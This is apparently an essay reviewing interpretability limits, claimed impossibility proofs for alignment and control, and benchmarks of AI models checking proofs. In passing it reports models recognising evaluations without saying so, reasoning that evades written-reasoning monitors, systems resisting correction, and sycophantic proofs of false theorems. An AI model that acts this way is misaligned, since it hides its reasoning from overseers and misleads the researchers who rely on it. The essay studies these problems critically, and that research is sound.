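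Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of interpretability "are not impossible to achieve", but that researchers should first define the task an explanation is for. Their theorem rules out one family of summaries as a general answer to questions about changes. It does not rule out other ways of inspecting the model.

### One network, several explanations

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the algorithm inside a neural network, but several algorithms may fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues that researchers can match many algorithms to the same network. A network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is small enough to check by hand.

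The network takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$. The first hidden unit outputs $a+b$. The second outputs $a+b-1$, or 0 if that is negative. The network subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| Inputs that are on | First unit | Second unit | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

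Here are three accounts of how it works:

- **Two tests.** The first unit detects whether either input is on and the second whether both are. The last step computes "either but not both".
- **A count.** The hidden layer holds the number of inputs that are on. The last step checks whether that number is one.
- **A finished answer.** The hidden layer already holds the answer, and the last step reads it out.

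Researchers test such accounts by swapping activations. They run the network on one input, overwrite part of its hidden layer with values from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. Suppose both inputs are on, but the second unit's value comes from a run with both off. Under the two-test account, the layer now represents "either, and not both", so the answer should be 1. The network computes $2-0=2$, so its answer is 1, as predicted. This account also passes every other single-unit swap. The other two accounts treat the layer as one variable, so researchers test them by swapping the whole layer, and both pass.

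They still disagree about whether the network has computed the answer before its last step. An auditor faces the same kind of question when asking whether a model had already identified its situation as a test when it began to reply.

It can also be unclear where in a network the mechanism is. Suppose a larger network contains two copies of this one, adds their results and answers 1 if the sum is above 0.5. Either copy works without the other, so two circuits that share no units each qualify as the XOR circuit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, where researchers can find different circuits for one behaviour depending on how they do the analysis.

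This differs from the non-identifiability of rewards, where the person's reward can't be observed. Every number in the XOR network is visible, and the only open question is which description to use. For modifying the network, the two-test account is the most useful of the three because it correctly predicts that deleting the second unit leaves a network that computes "either". The other two accounts make no prediction about that.

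Some accounts of what the network computes are wrong. For example, the network can't be checking whether only $a$ is on and then whether only $b$ is on, because the hidden layer is identical in those two cases and so contains no information about which input was on.

### When any map will do

Causal abstraction generalizes the swapping test. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

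Sutter and colleagues proved that this test is empty if the map can be anything. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
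5. The network solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of every such network. The second assumption, that no two inputs share the same activations, is the important one because it means the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations, calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated, and translate the result back into activations that give the right output. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network. The result does not apply to the XOR network, because its hidden layer discards information.

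The paper's abstract describes the result as mapping "any neural network" to "any algorithm", which leaves out the fifth assumption. In the experiments, though, the problem also appeared in networks that could not do the task. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who is not giving. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained model, and their fit improved roughly in step with the model's ability.

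Restricting the test to linear maps therefore makes it informative again, but requires an assumption about how networks store information. Many interpretability researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, which a linear map can pick out. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts do not. Researchers may miss those concepts if they use only linear maps, but allowing any map may lead them to find concepts that are not there. They have no agreed rule for how much flexibility to allow.

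Other safeguards help but don't settle the question. One is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. If the method finds the algorithm there too, it has revealed nothing about what training produced. Another is to test the map on new inputs, because the theorem guarantees only that some map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. New inputs of the same kind are not enough, because the perfect scores on random models already came from examples held out of training. On a different task, even the flexible maps failed to fit one proposed algorithm, with accuracy stuck near 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. The theorem is valid, but how easily a given method can mislead a researcher is still an empirical question.

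### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agree on what makes a circuit good, they still have to find one. They hope that networks carry out their tasks with small circuits. A network with 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ possible subsets of units, which is too many to try.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether cleverer methods could avoid the search. For simple layered networks, they proved that many versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's answer to one input. Many stay hard even when an approximate solution is enough. The basic results assume that P differs from NP, which the refutation of ETH does not contradict. Adolfi and colleagues also found that many versions stay hard when features such as the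 size of the circuit are small. Results of that type usually rest on a further conjecture that ETH would have implied, so the refutation removes one reason to believe that conjecture.

A weaker requirement can make the problem easy. Adolfi and colleagues show that a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which has at least one unit it cannot do without, is quick to find for a single input. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, listed in any order, and gives its usual answer with all of them switched on but a different answer with none. A binary search starts by testing the first 500 units alone. If they give the usual answer, it tests the first 250 next, and otherwise the first 750. After about ten tests, this finds a number $k$ such that the first $k$ units give the usual answer and the first $k-1$ do not. Those $k$ units form a circuit that needs its last unit, but it may contain hundreds of others that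 could be removed.

That is enough to identify one point where an intervention would change the answer, but not enough to support a claim to have found the mechanism. Finding a circuit that agrees with the network on every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate circuit raises the same difficulty as the NP-complete verification problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. None of the hardness results rules out methods that work well on the networks training produces, whose structure may be far from the worst case.

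### What researchers have found in practice

Two leading interpretability teams have shifted away from seeking a complete account of what networks compute. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety, and was measuring progress by empirical feedback. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

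The theorems did not predict this change in any detail. They made a fast, general method for finding the smallest circuits unlikely, because the problem is hard in the worst case, but they could not show how well the methods people tried would work on trained language models. Difficulty after years of work is evidence about those methods and models, but it does not come close to proving impossibility. Lindsey also gives reasons for the change that are unrelated to failure. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted.

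Translating activations into text has gone better, and no theorem predicted that either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented itself as being under evaluation but didn't write this. Tests of behaviour alone can miss such cases. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with access to the descriptions than without it.

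Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not cover this method, but their result is still a reason for caution. A pair of language models is a very flexible map, and a fluent description may contain things that the translator added. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction, the two copies could in principle settle on descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction but are false when read normally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. They found that the descriptions grew more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic has also developed a stricter tool that keeps the linear restriction. This improved "lens", described in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (2026), reads out the concepts at each layer through a single linear map and recovers intermediate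 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on text translation in production, but the method is not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for it is growing because the alternative, reading what models write as they reason, is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

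## Do these results together show that alignment is impossible?

Most of the theorems so far rule out one way of guaranteeing alignment but not others. Several researchers have combined such results, or added broader arguments of their own, and concluded that alignment itself is impossible. That could mean that no aligned system can exist, that one could exist but nobody could prove it aligned, or that no single test works for every system. A commenter on the forum post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, who draws similar distinctions, thinks only the claim about a general test is true. These distinctions matter because, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, an AI could be safe even if a given formal system contains no proof of it.

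### The five pillars of *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most mathematical of the sweeping arguments, starting with an "Enumeration Paradox". Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down all the rules for behaving well. A model learns rules from examples, so a safe model needs examples that mark the boundaries of every rule. Yao argues that someone would already have to know the rules in full to produce those examples.

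That last step fails for many rules. Native speakers can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without being able to state the rules, and language models have learned grammar from those speakers' writing. A difficulty remains where people can neither state the rule nor recognise the right answer.

Yao then offers five "pillars of impossibility" as mathematical confirmation.

| Pillar | Claim | What the claim depends on |
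|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Safe policies take up no volume in the space of policies | A faulty proof, discussed below |
| Computational | Checking safety is infeasible in the worst case | A tolerance too small to allow a single failing input |
| Statistical | Nobody can collect enough examples of rare disasters | Models learn about disasters only from real ones, not from simulations or written descriptions |
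| Information | No feasible network can store all the safety rules | An unmeasured assumption that the rules are mostly arbitrary |
| Dynamic | Training for capability works against safety | A two-sentence sketch |

In the geometric pillar, safe policies have "measure zero", like a single point on a dartboard, which a random throw has no chance of hitting. But exact solutions have measure zero in most continuous problems that training solves. Suppose a model has two weights and its error is shaped like a bowl, with the best weights at the bottom. If every training step halves the distance to the bottom, training never reaches it, but after 30 steps less than a billionth of the distance remains. Yao's related theorem that training paths never meet the set of perfectly safe policies would hold in this example, but it would not be a practical problem. The theorem also assumes as an axiom that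 almost every path starting outside the safe set stays outside.

The important question is whether *nearly* safe policies, or policies that are safe with room to spare, are also that rare. Yao claims to prove that policies with a safety margin of at least $\varepsilon$ have measure zero. The margin is the distance from the possible inputs to the nearest point where behaviour becomes unsafe. Yao notes that this margin varies continuously with the weights, which is enough to refute the theorem. Suppose a model outputs $wx+b$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and a negative output is unsafe. With both weights at 1, the output turns negative only below $x=-1$, so the margin is 1. If the required margin is 0.5, every pair of weights between 0.9 and 1.1 also passes, and those pairs fill a square of positive area. The proof assumes that a tiny change in the weights can always push the margin below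 the limit, but this is true only of policies right at the limit.

Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1 per cent. Yao presents this as support, but if safe policies had measure zero, random sampling would almost surely have found none. Training also searches far more efficiently than random sampling.

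### What happens when some error is allowed

Yao argues that the results carry over from perfect safety to any small error rate. But the general proof of this wrongly treats the policies that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a strict one. The subset relation runs the other way, since every policy with an error below 0.001 also has an error below 0.01. In the bowl example, any disc around the bottom has area even though the bottom itself has none.

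The computational argument is sounder, and resembles the hardness result for ReLU networks by Katz and colleagues. Yao proves that the difficulty persists for inputs of $m$ bits if the permitted failure rate is below $2^{-m}$. Since there are only $2^m$ inputs, a single failing input exceeds that rate, so the theorem about approximate safety still covers only perfect safety.

Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most $10^{-9}$ from powerful AI, and says this "falls squarely within this intractable region" for complex systems. But the region shrinks as systems grow. Once the input length $m$ reaches 30 bits, less than four characters of text, $10^{-9}$ is larger than $2^{-m}$ and the proof no longer applies. Billions of random, realistic tests can then roughly check whether a system meets the limit.

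Yao's defence of worst-case analysis is more persuasive, because a capable AI with bad aims would itself be an adversary looking for rare failures. But the checking theorem concerns the policies that are hardest to check. Developers could build a policy that is easier to check, unless they let an AI design its own successor.

Yao calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", but later writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility". The paper ends with three options: limiting capability so that checking stays feasible, accepting some risk, or finding systems that are safe by construction. The third option only makes sense if safe AI is possible.

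### Großmann's three claims

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) relies less on new mathematics. Großmann first claims that alignment has no well-defined target, because human values conflict and change, and AI may help change them. If years of talking to chatbots make people more accepting of AI autonomy, a system could later pass a test that it would fail today.

Großmann also objects to judging alignment by outcomes. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, exactly as its makers wished. If Transformers later did great harm, an outcome-based definition would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. This is a good argument for fixing the target in advance, and Großmann accepts that developers can do so for narrow tasks, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. For broader values, some philosophers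 propose choosing principles by a fair procedure. Großmann replies that someone must then define what makes a procedure fair. That is true, but courts and parliaments work without an agreed definition of perfect fairness.

The second claim is that alignment is unsolvable even with a fixed target. Großmann's argument for this depends on treating "solved" as "guaranteed under open-ended conditions". Großmann concedes that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results do not make every system or property hard to verify. The title and abstract omit these qualifications.

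Großmann argues against settling for near-perfect alignment because rare failures accumulate. A thousand bad recipes would be a nuisance, but a single failure that copies itself to other machines could be a disaster. How much reliability is enough therefore depends on what the failures do, and no theorem about verification can determine that.

The third claim, that aligned systems can still produce harmful results together, is the strongest and does not need an impossibility theorem. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing. When a program sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and the program responds by sending still more. In another study, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but scored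 worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that none of the multi-agent studies first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Even if they had, the claim would show that alignment is not enough, and alignment could still be both possible and necessary.

### Can anyone control or predict a smarter system?

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot have both full control of a superintelligence and full safety. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop, or ignore orders and take the passenger to the gym. The more the car decides, the less harm a bad order can do, but the less control the passenger has.

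This is a real tradeoff, but people settle similar ones by dividing control. For example, a lift passenger chooses the floor but cannot open the doors between floors. Yampolskiy rejects such compromises because, where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He uses that premise to get from "nobody can fully control advanced AI" to "the control problem is not solvable". But the probability of survival can take any value, even though humanity either survives or does not, and cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would matter enormously. Yampolskiy accepts that "safer AI" is achievable.

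Yampolskiy also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average cases to future work. A solution to the hardest case would cover the easier ones, but failing to solve it would not show that the easier ones are unsolvable. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. But he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, pointing out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it.

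In an essay written for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, since nobody can know that a system is aligned without predicting roughly what it will do. They accept that the halting problem does not prevent people from making reliable calculators. Their own argument has three steps:

1. No intelligent system can know with certainty what it will decide before it has thought the matter through.
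2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run the method on itself.
3. It would then know the result of its own deliberation in advance, which contradicts step 1. So no such method exists.

The argument works only if the safety method reveals more than safety requires. A cook can be certain of not poisoning the guests while still undecided between pasta and ratatouille. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions, since people often predict their own choices with high confidence. They object to those predictions by citing a theorem, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as what it controls. But a thermostat only has to detect whether a room is too cold, which suggests that a much simpler controller can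 be enough.

Another argument for uncontrollability comes from evolution. If machines could build and maintain more machines without human help, designs that happened to promote their own spread would become more common, and the conditions that suit them might be deadly to people. This argument works only if nobody steers the process, and a sufficiently capable aligned AI might notice the danger and prevent it. One reply is that no controller can track every side effect of its own parts, but this again matters only if control has to be complete.

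### Do the limits add up?

The results might still prove more together than separately, if each rules out a solution that the others leave open. Developers who cannot infer people's values from behaviour might plan to correct the system later, but the system may resist. They might look for a proof that it won't, but no algorithm can provide one for every safe program. A model that passes its tests may still behave differently elsewhere, and more than one explanation can fit what researchers find inside it.

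These results would prove alignment impossible only if they covered every possible approach to alignment and ruled out imperfect methods too. Nobody has a complete list of approaches, and most of the theorems stop applying once developers accept an extra assumption, reject some safe systems, or tolerate a small error rate. Even many proofs that certainty is unattainable would not show that an acceptable level of risk is unattainable. Yao's pillars are also not independent of one another, since a theorem in the statistical pillar takes as a premise the claim that safe policies are rare.

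Imperfect safeguards can also be more effective in combination. If training, testing and monitoring each fail to stop one dangerous system in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three, provided their failures are independent.

A better case for pessimism is that the ways around these results depend on each other. Testing is more informative if the model cannot recognise tests, and finding out whether it can may require understanding its internals. Limiting how far a system exploits a proxy requires estimating how well the proxy tracks the real goal. These dependencies could make the whole problem much harder than any part of it, but we need evidence about real systems to know how much harder.

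### Impossibility as a reason to halt AI development

Some people want a proof of impossibility for political reasons. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* refers to the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The post proposes a $10 million prize for a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment at ever higher levels of intelligence. Its author imagines a senator using the proof to ask the head of an AI company whether the company is knowingly working to replace humanity.

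One commenter replies that the company head would say the proof's assumptions do not apply. Another points out that people need only one aligned AI, not a test for all of them, and doubts that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop a developer who felt 99.9 per cent sure. The second commenter adds that anyone who could persuade the world to require proof of alignment before launch would already have mostly won the policy battle. Few developers demand a perfect guarantee. Anthropic's August risk report, for instance, argued that the risk from its models was low, not that it was zero.

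The same premise can also support opposite policies. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strong political measures against further increases in AI capability and put the burden of proof on developers, although they say their argument should not discourage safety research. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) also holds that full alignment is mathematically impossible, but recommends a variety of competing AIs. It argues that the chance that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. With ten independent AIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, that chance is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one is harmful is 65 per cent, so the plan works only if the other AIs can restrain the harmful ones.

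Prominent calls to halt development are based on predicted danger and do not depend on an impossibility theorem. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) say that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause "an unprecedented catastrophe". ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, cites experts who compare the extinction risk to that of nuclear war. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. A large enough risk could justify a ban even if alignment is possible. In a statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI wants development to stop until alignment is solved, which assumes that a solution may exist. Großmann worries that waiting for a solution will delay work on making institutions more resilient.

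The lack of a theorem ruling out alignment also doesn't show that it will succeed. Commenters on the prize proposal argue that a mind with good values must be possible because decent, intelligent people exist, and that one could simulate such people at 10,000 times normal speed. The post's author replies that greater power might bring temptations they had never faced. Even if they stayed decent, that would not show that training can produce such a mind, or that developers will manage it before they build something dangerous. Yudkowsky, in passages that Yampolskiy quotes, says he would feel "very relaxed" about solving the problem with 200 years and no penalty for failure. Without such conditions, he considers it more likely that the problem is solvable but nobody will solve it in time.

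## How well do AI models check proofs and judge arguments?

Some impossibility arguments fail at a single mathematical step, such as Yao's claim that policies with a safety margin have measure zero. Others fail in their informal reasoning, as when Yampolskiy treats anything short of complete safety as no safety at all. An AI model that helps a researcher weigh such arguments needs to be able to check proofs and judge informal reasoning.

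### Solving problems and resisting false ones

Models are now very good at solving mathematical problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Models are also good at finding counterexamples, which matters here because a single working design would refute an impossibility claim.

The best-known case is the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about maps whose coordinates are polynomials. It states that if the determinant of such a map's partial derivatives is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map reverses it. In July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by multiplying out the polynomials and confirming that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that two different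 points land in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. The post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes another machine-made counterexample, about a thousand lines long, which answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's.

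A false proof is harder to spot than a false counterexample, and models have often written false proofs on request. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested ten models on 504 false theorems in *BrokenMath*. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and used a language model to make each one false but plausible. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then reviewed the altered problems. In one original problem, the task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with six given corners. The answer is 44, but in the altered version the task is to prove that it is 40.

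GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" 29.0 per cent of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2 per cent. Petrov and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user asserts. Sycophancy was more common on harder problems. On problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original, and 47.7 per cent when it could not.

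*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar test with research mathematics. BrokenArXiv, part of the evaluation platform MathArena, consists of 87 statements from the abstracts of new papers, altered so that each is false if the paper is right. A model passes if it calls the statement false or says that it has no proof. The table compares these results with the same models' scores for writing proofs on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

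| Model | Score on olympiad proofs | False research statements resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, yet it claimed to prove most of the false statements. If a researcher had asked it to prove that some safety method cannot work, a confident proof would have been weak evidence for the claim. GPT-5.5 did much better, which suggests that this weakness can shrink quickly, and developers have since released stronger models. The models also had to work without web search or other tools, which researchers would normally let them use.

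### Finding the error in a written proof

Refusing to prove a false statement and finding an error in someone else's proof are different skills. A model can pass BrokenArXiv by finding a counterexample, or by detecting that its own attempt has failed, without examining anyone's argument. But a proof can reach a true conclusion by an invalid step, in which case the conclusion has no counterexample. For instance, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. A reviewer has to find the invalid step, and also avoid rejecting sound proofs.

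*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject valid proofs and accept invalid ones, using 888 model-written proofs labelled by experts with doctoral-level training. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 per cent of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9 per cent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, accepting 78.9 per cent of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3 per cent of the invalid ones. The two models were much closer at writing undergraduate-level proofs, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.5. A model can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. When GPT-5.5 had to identify the fault as well, its success rate on invalid proofs fell to 55.1 per cent.

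How informative such a verdict is depends on what share of the proofs are valid. If only one in ten of the impossibility proofs a researcher receives is valid, then at the rates above, a proof that Opus 4.8 accepted would have about a 15 per cent chance of being valid, and one that GPT-5.5 accepted about 25 per cent. A rejection by Opus 4.8 would be much more informative. It so rarely rejects a valid proof that one it rejected would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being valid. These rates may be too pessimistic for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts.

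Newer models do better on competition mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) averaged each model's accuracy on correct and incorrect olympiad solutions, so that random guessing would score 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.2 and Claude Opus 5 81.8. They also built a test on which the best model labelled every step correctly in 80.3 per cent of proofs. The test's labels came from the proof checker Lean and a second model, and some are probably wrong. For each of the two most common categories of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps that labels of this kind had marked as errors, and judged 13 of them to be sound.

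Systems designed for checking can be more reliable than a single model with a simple prompt. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) describes an automated checker that agrees with human experts more than 90 per cent of the time on proofs in theoretical computer science, the field behind many of the alignment theorems. For the olympiad proofs above, a panel of three models gave almost every solution the same score as human reviewers. But individual graders varied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1 per cent, compared with a human score of 47.0 per cent.

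### Errors in research papers

Research papers are harder to check than competition solutions because they are longer and rely on specialised definitions and earlier results. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. They compared two ways of using a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, to find those errors. The model either read the paper as written, or first rewrote it as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and then checked each block separately.

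An olympiad solution shows why the blocks help. It first proves that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative, then later treats this as showing that all the non-zero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A reader following a long argument can easily miss this error, but it stands out when the earlier result appears next to the step that relies on it.

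The block method worked better, but even after eight runs both methods missed about 40 per cent of the known errors. Both also reported several problems per paper that matched none of the corrections. Some of these may be real errors, since authors don't find or announce every mistake, so the count is an upper limit on false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues got a clearer measure from 16 proofs in which expert referees had listed 24 errors. A single run of GPT-5.5 with the block method found 66 per cent of those errors, and 77 per cent of its reports were correct.

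A larger test from November 2026 includes more recent models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models, introduces MathErrataBench, a set of 200 preprints with 717 known issues. Most come from the authors' corrections in later versions. A review counts as perfect if the model finds every listed issue in a paper and describes each one correctly, including how serious it is.

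| Model | All issues found | Serious issues found | Issues in prose claims found | Papers reviewed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 74.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 36.6% | 5.5% |

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, but its usefulness as a reviewer also depends on how many false alarms it raised, which the scoring does not penalise. Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models. Its roughly 3,000 reports covered 555 of the listed issues, and the test does not show how many of the remaining reports described real issues. The comparison is also not quite fair, because Astra and Opus 5.5 ran at their maximum reasoning setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at medium.

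The figures for prose claims that go beyond the mathematics matter most for impossibility results. For example, a paper's text may state a faster rate of convergence than its analysis proves. The 11 models tested found an average of 35 per cent of these claims, compared with 50 per cent of the issues in formal results. Alignment papers often have this fault, as in the overbroad abstract by Sutter and colleagues. The preprints in MathErrataBench are mostly about numerical analysis, so the results give little evidence about whether a model would notice that a theorem's assumptions do not describe real AI systems.

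### Judging an argument that has no proof

No-go arguments often have no formal proof to check and no agreed answer to compare with a model's verdict. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions of this kind conceptual. They address the problem by having experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, for instance, can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

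One item in their dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection at or near 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, and a person can accept it without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything. A better objection, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise has moral content, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the first objection 0.9 for strength. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches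 a wrong conclusion without much thought.

The dataset, called LMCA, has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 objections, on topics including philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts do not agree perfectly, so even an ideal judge would score about 85.

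LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Two other tests contribute 20 per cent each. One checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example that it never rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The other consists of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, of which Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent correctly. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). The estimated ceiling is about 91, because an ideal judge would score 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

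A high correlation shows that a model ranks objections in roughly the same order as the experts, but not that it gives them the right weight. If a model rated every objection 0.2 too high, its correlation with the experts would stay the same. Such a model could identify the best reply to an impossibility argument and still be too quick to conclude that the reply refutes it.

### What agreement with a few experts measures

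Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the objections in LMCA, so the score mainly measures agreement with one careful researcher. There is some evidence that her ratings are not idiosyncratic, since other researchers who rated the same objections agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them. For about 50 objections, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them.

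However, those raters work in the same small field and may share assumptions, which measuring their agreement would not detect. On impossibility arguments, for example, Yampolskiy dismisses partial safety, while many safety researchers spend their careers trying to reduce risks that they cannot eliminate. If all the raters held one of these views, a model could raise its score by adopting it. In the 2025 version of the dataset, a model could also partly guess the rating from the writing style, because objections written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.

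Researchers also use impossibility claims to decide which projects to pursue, and models have done poorly at comparing projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

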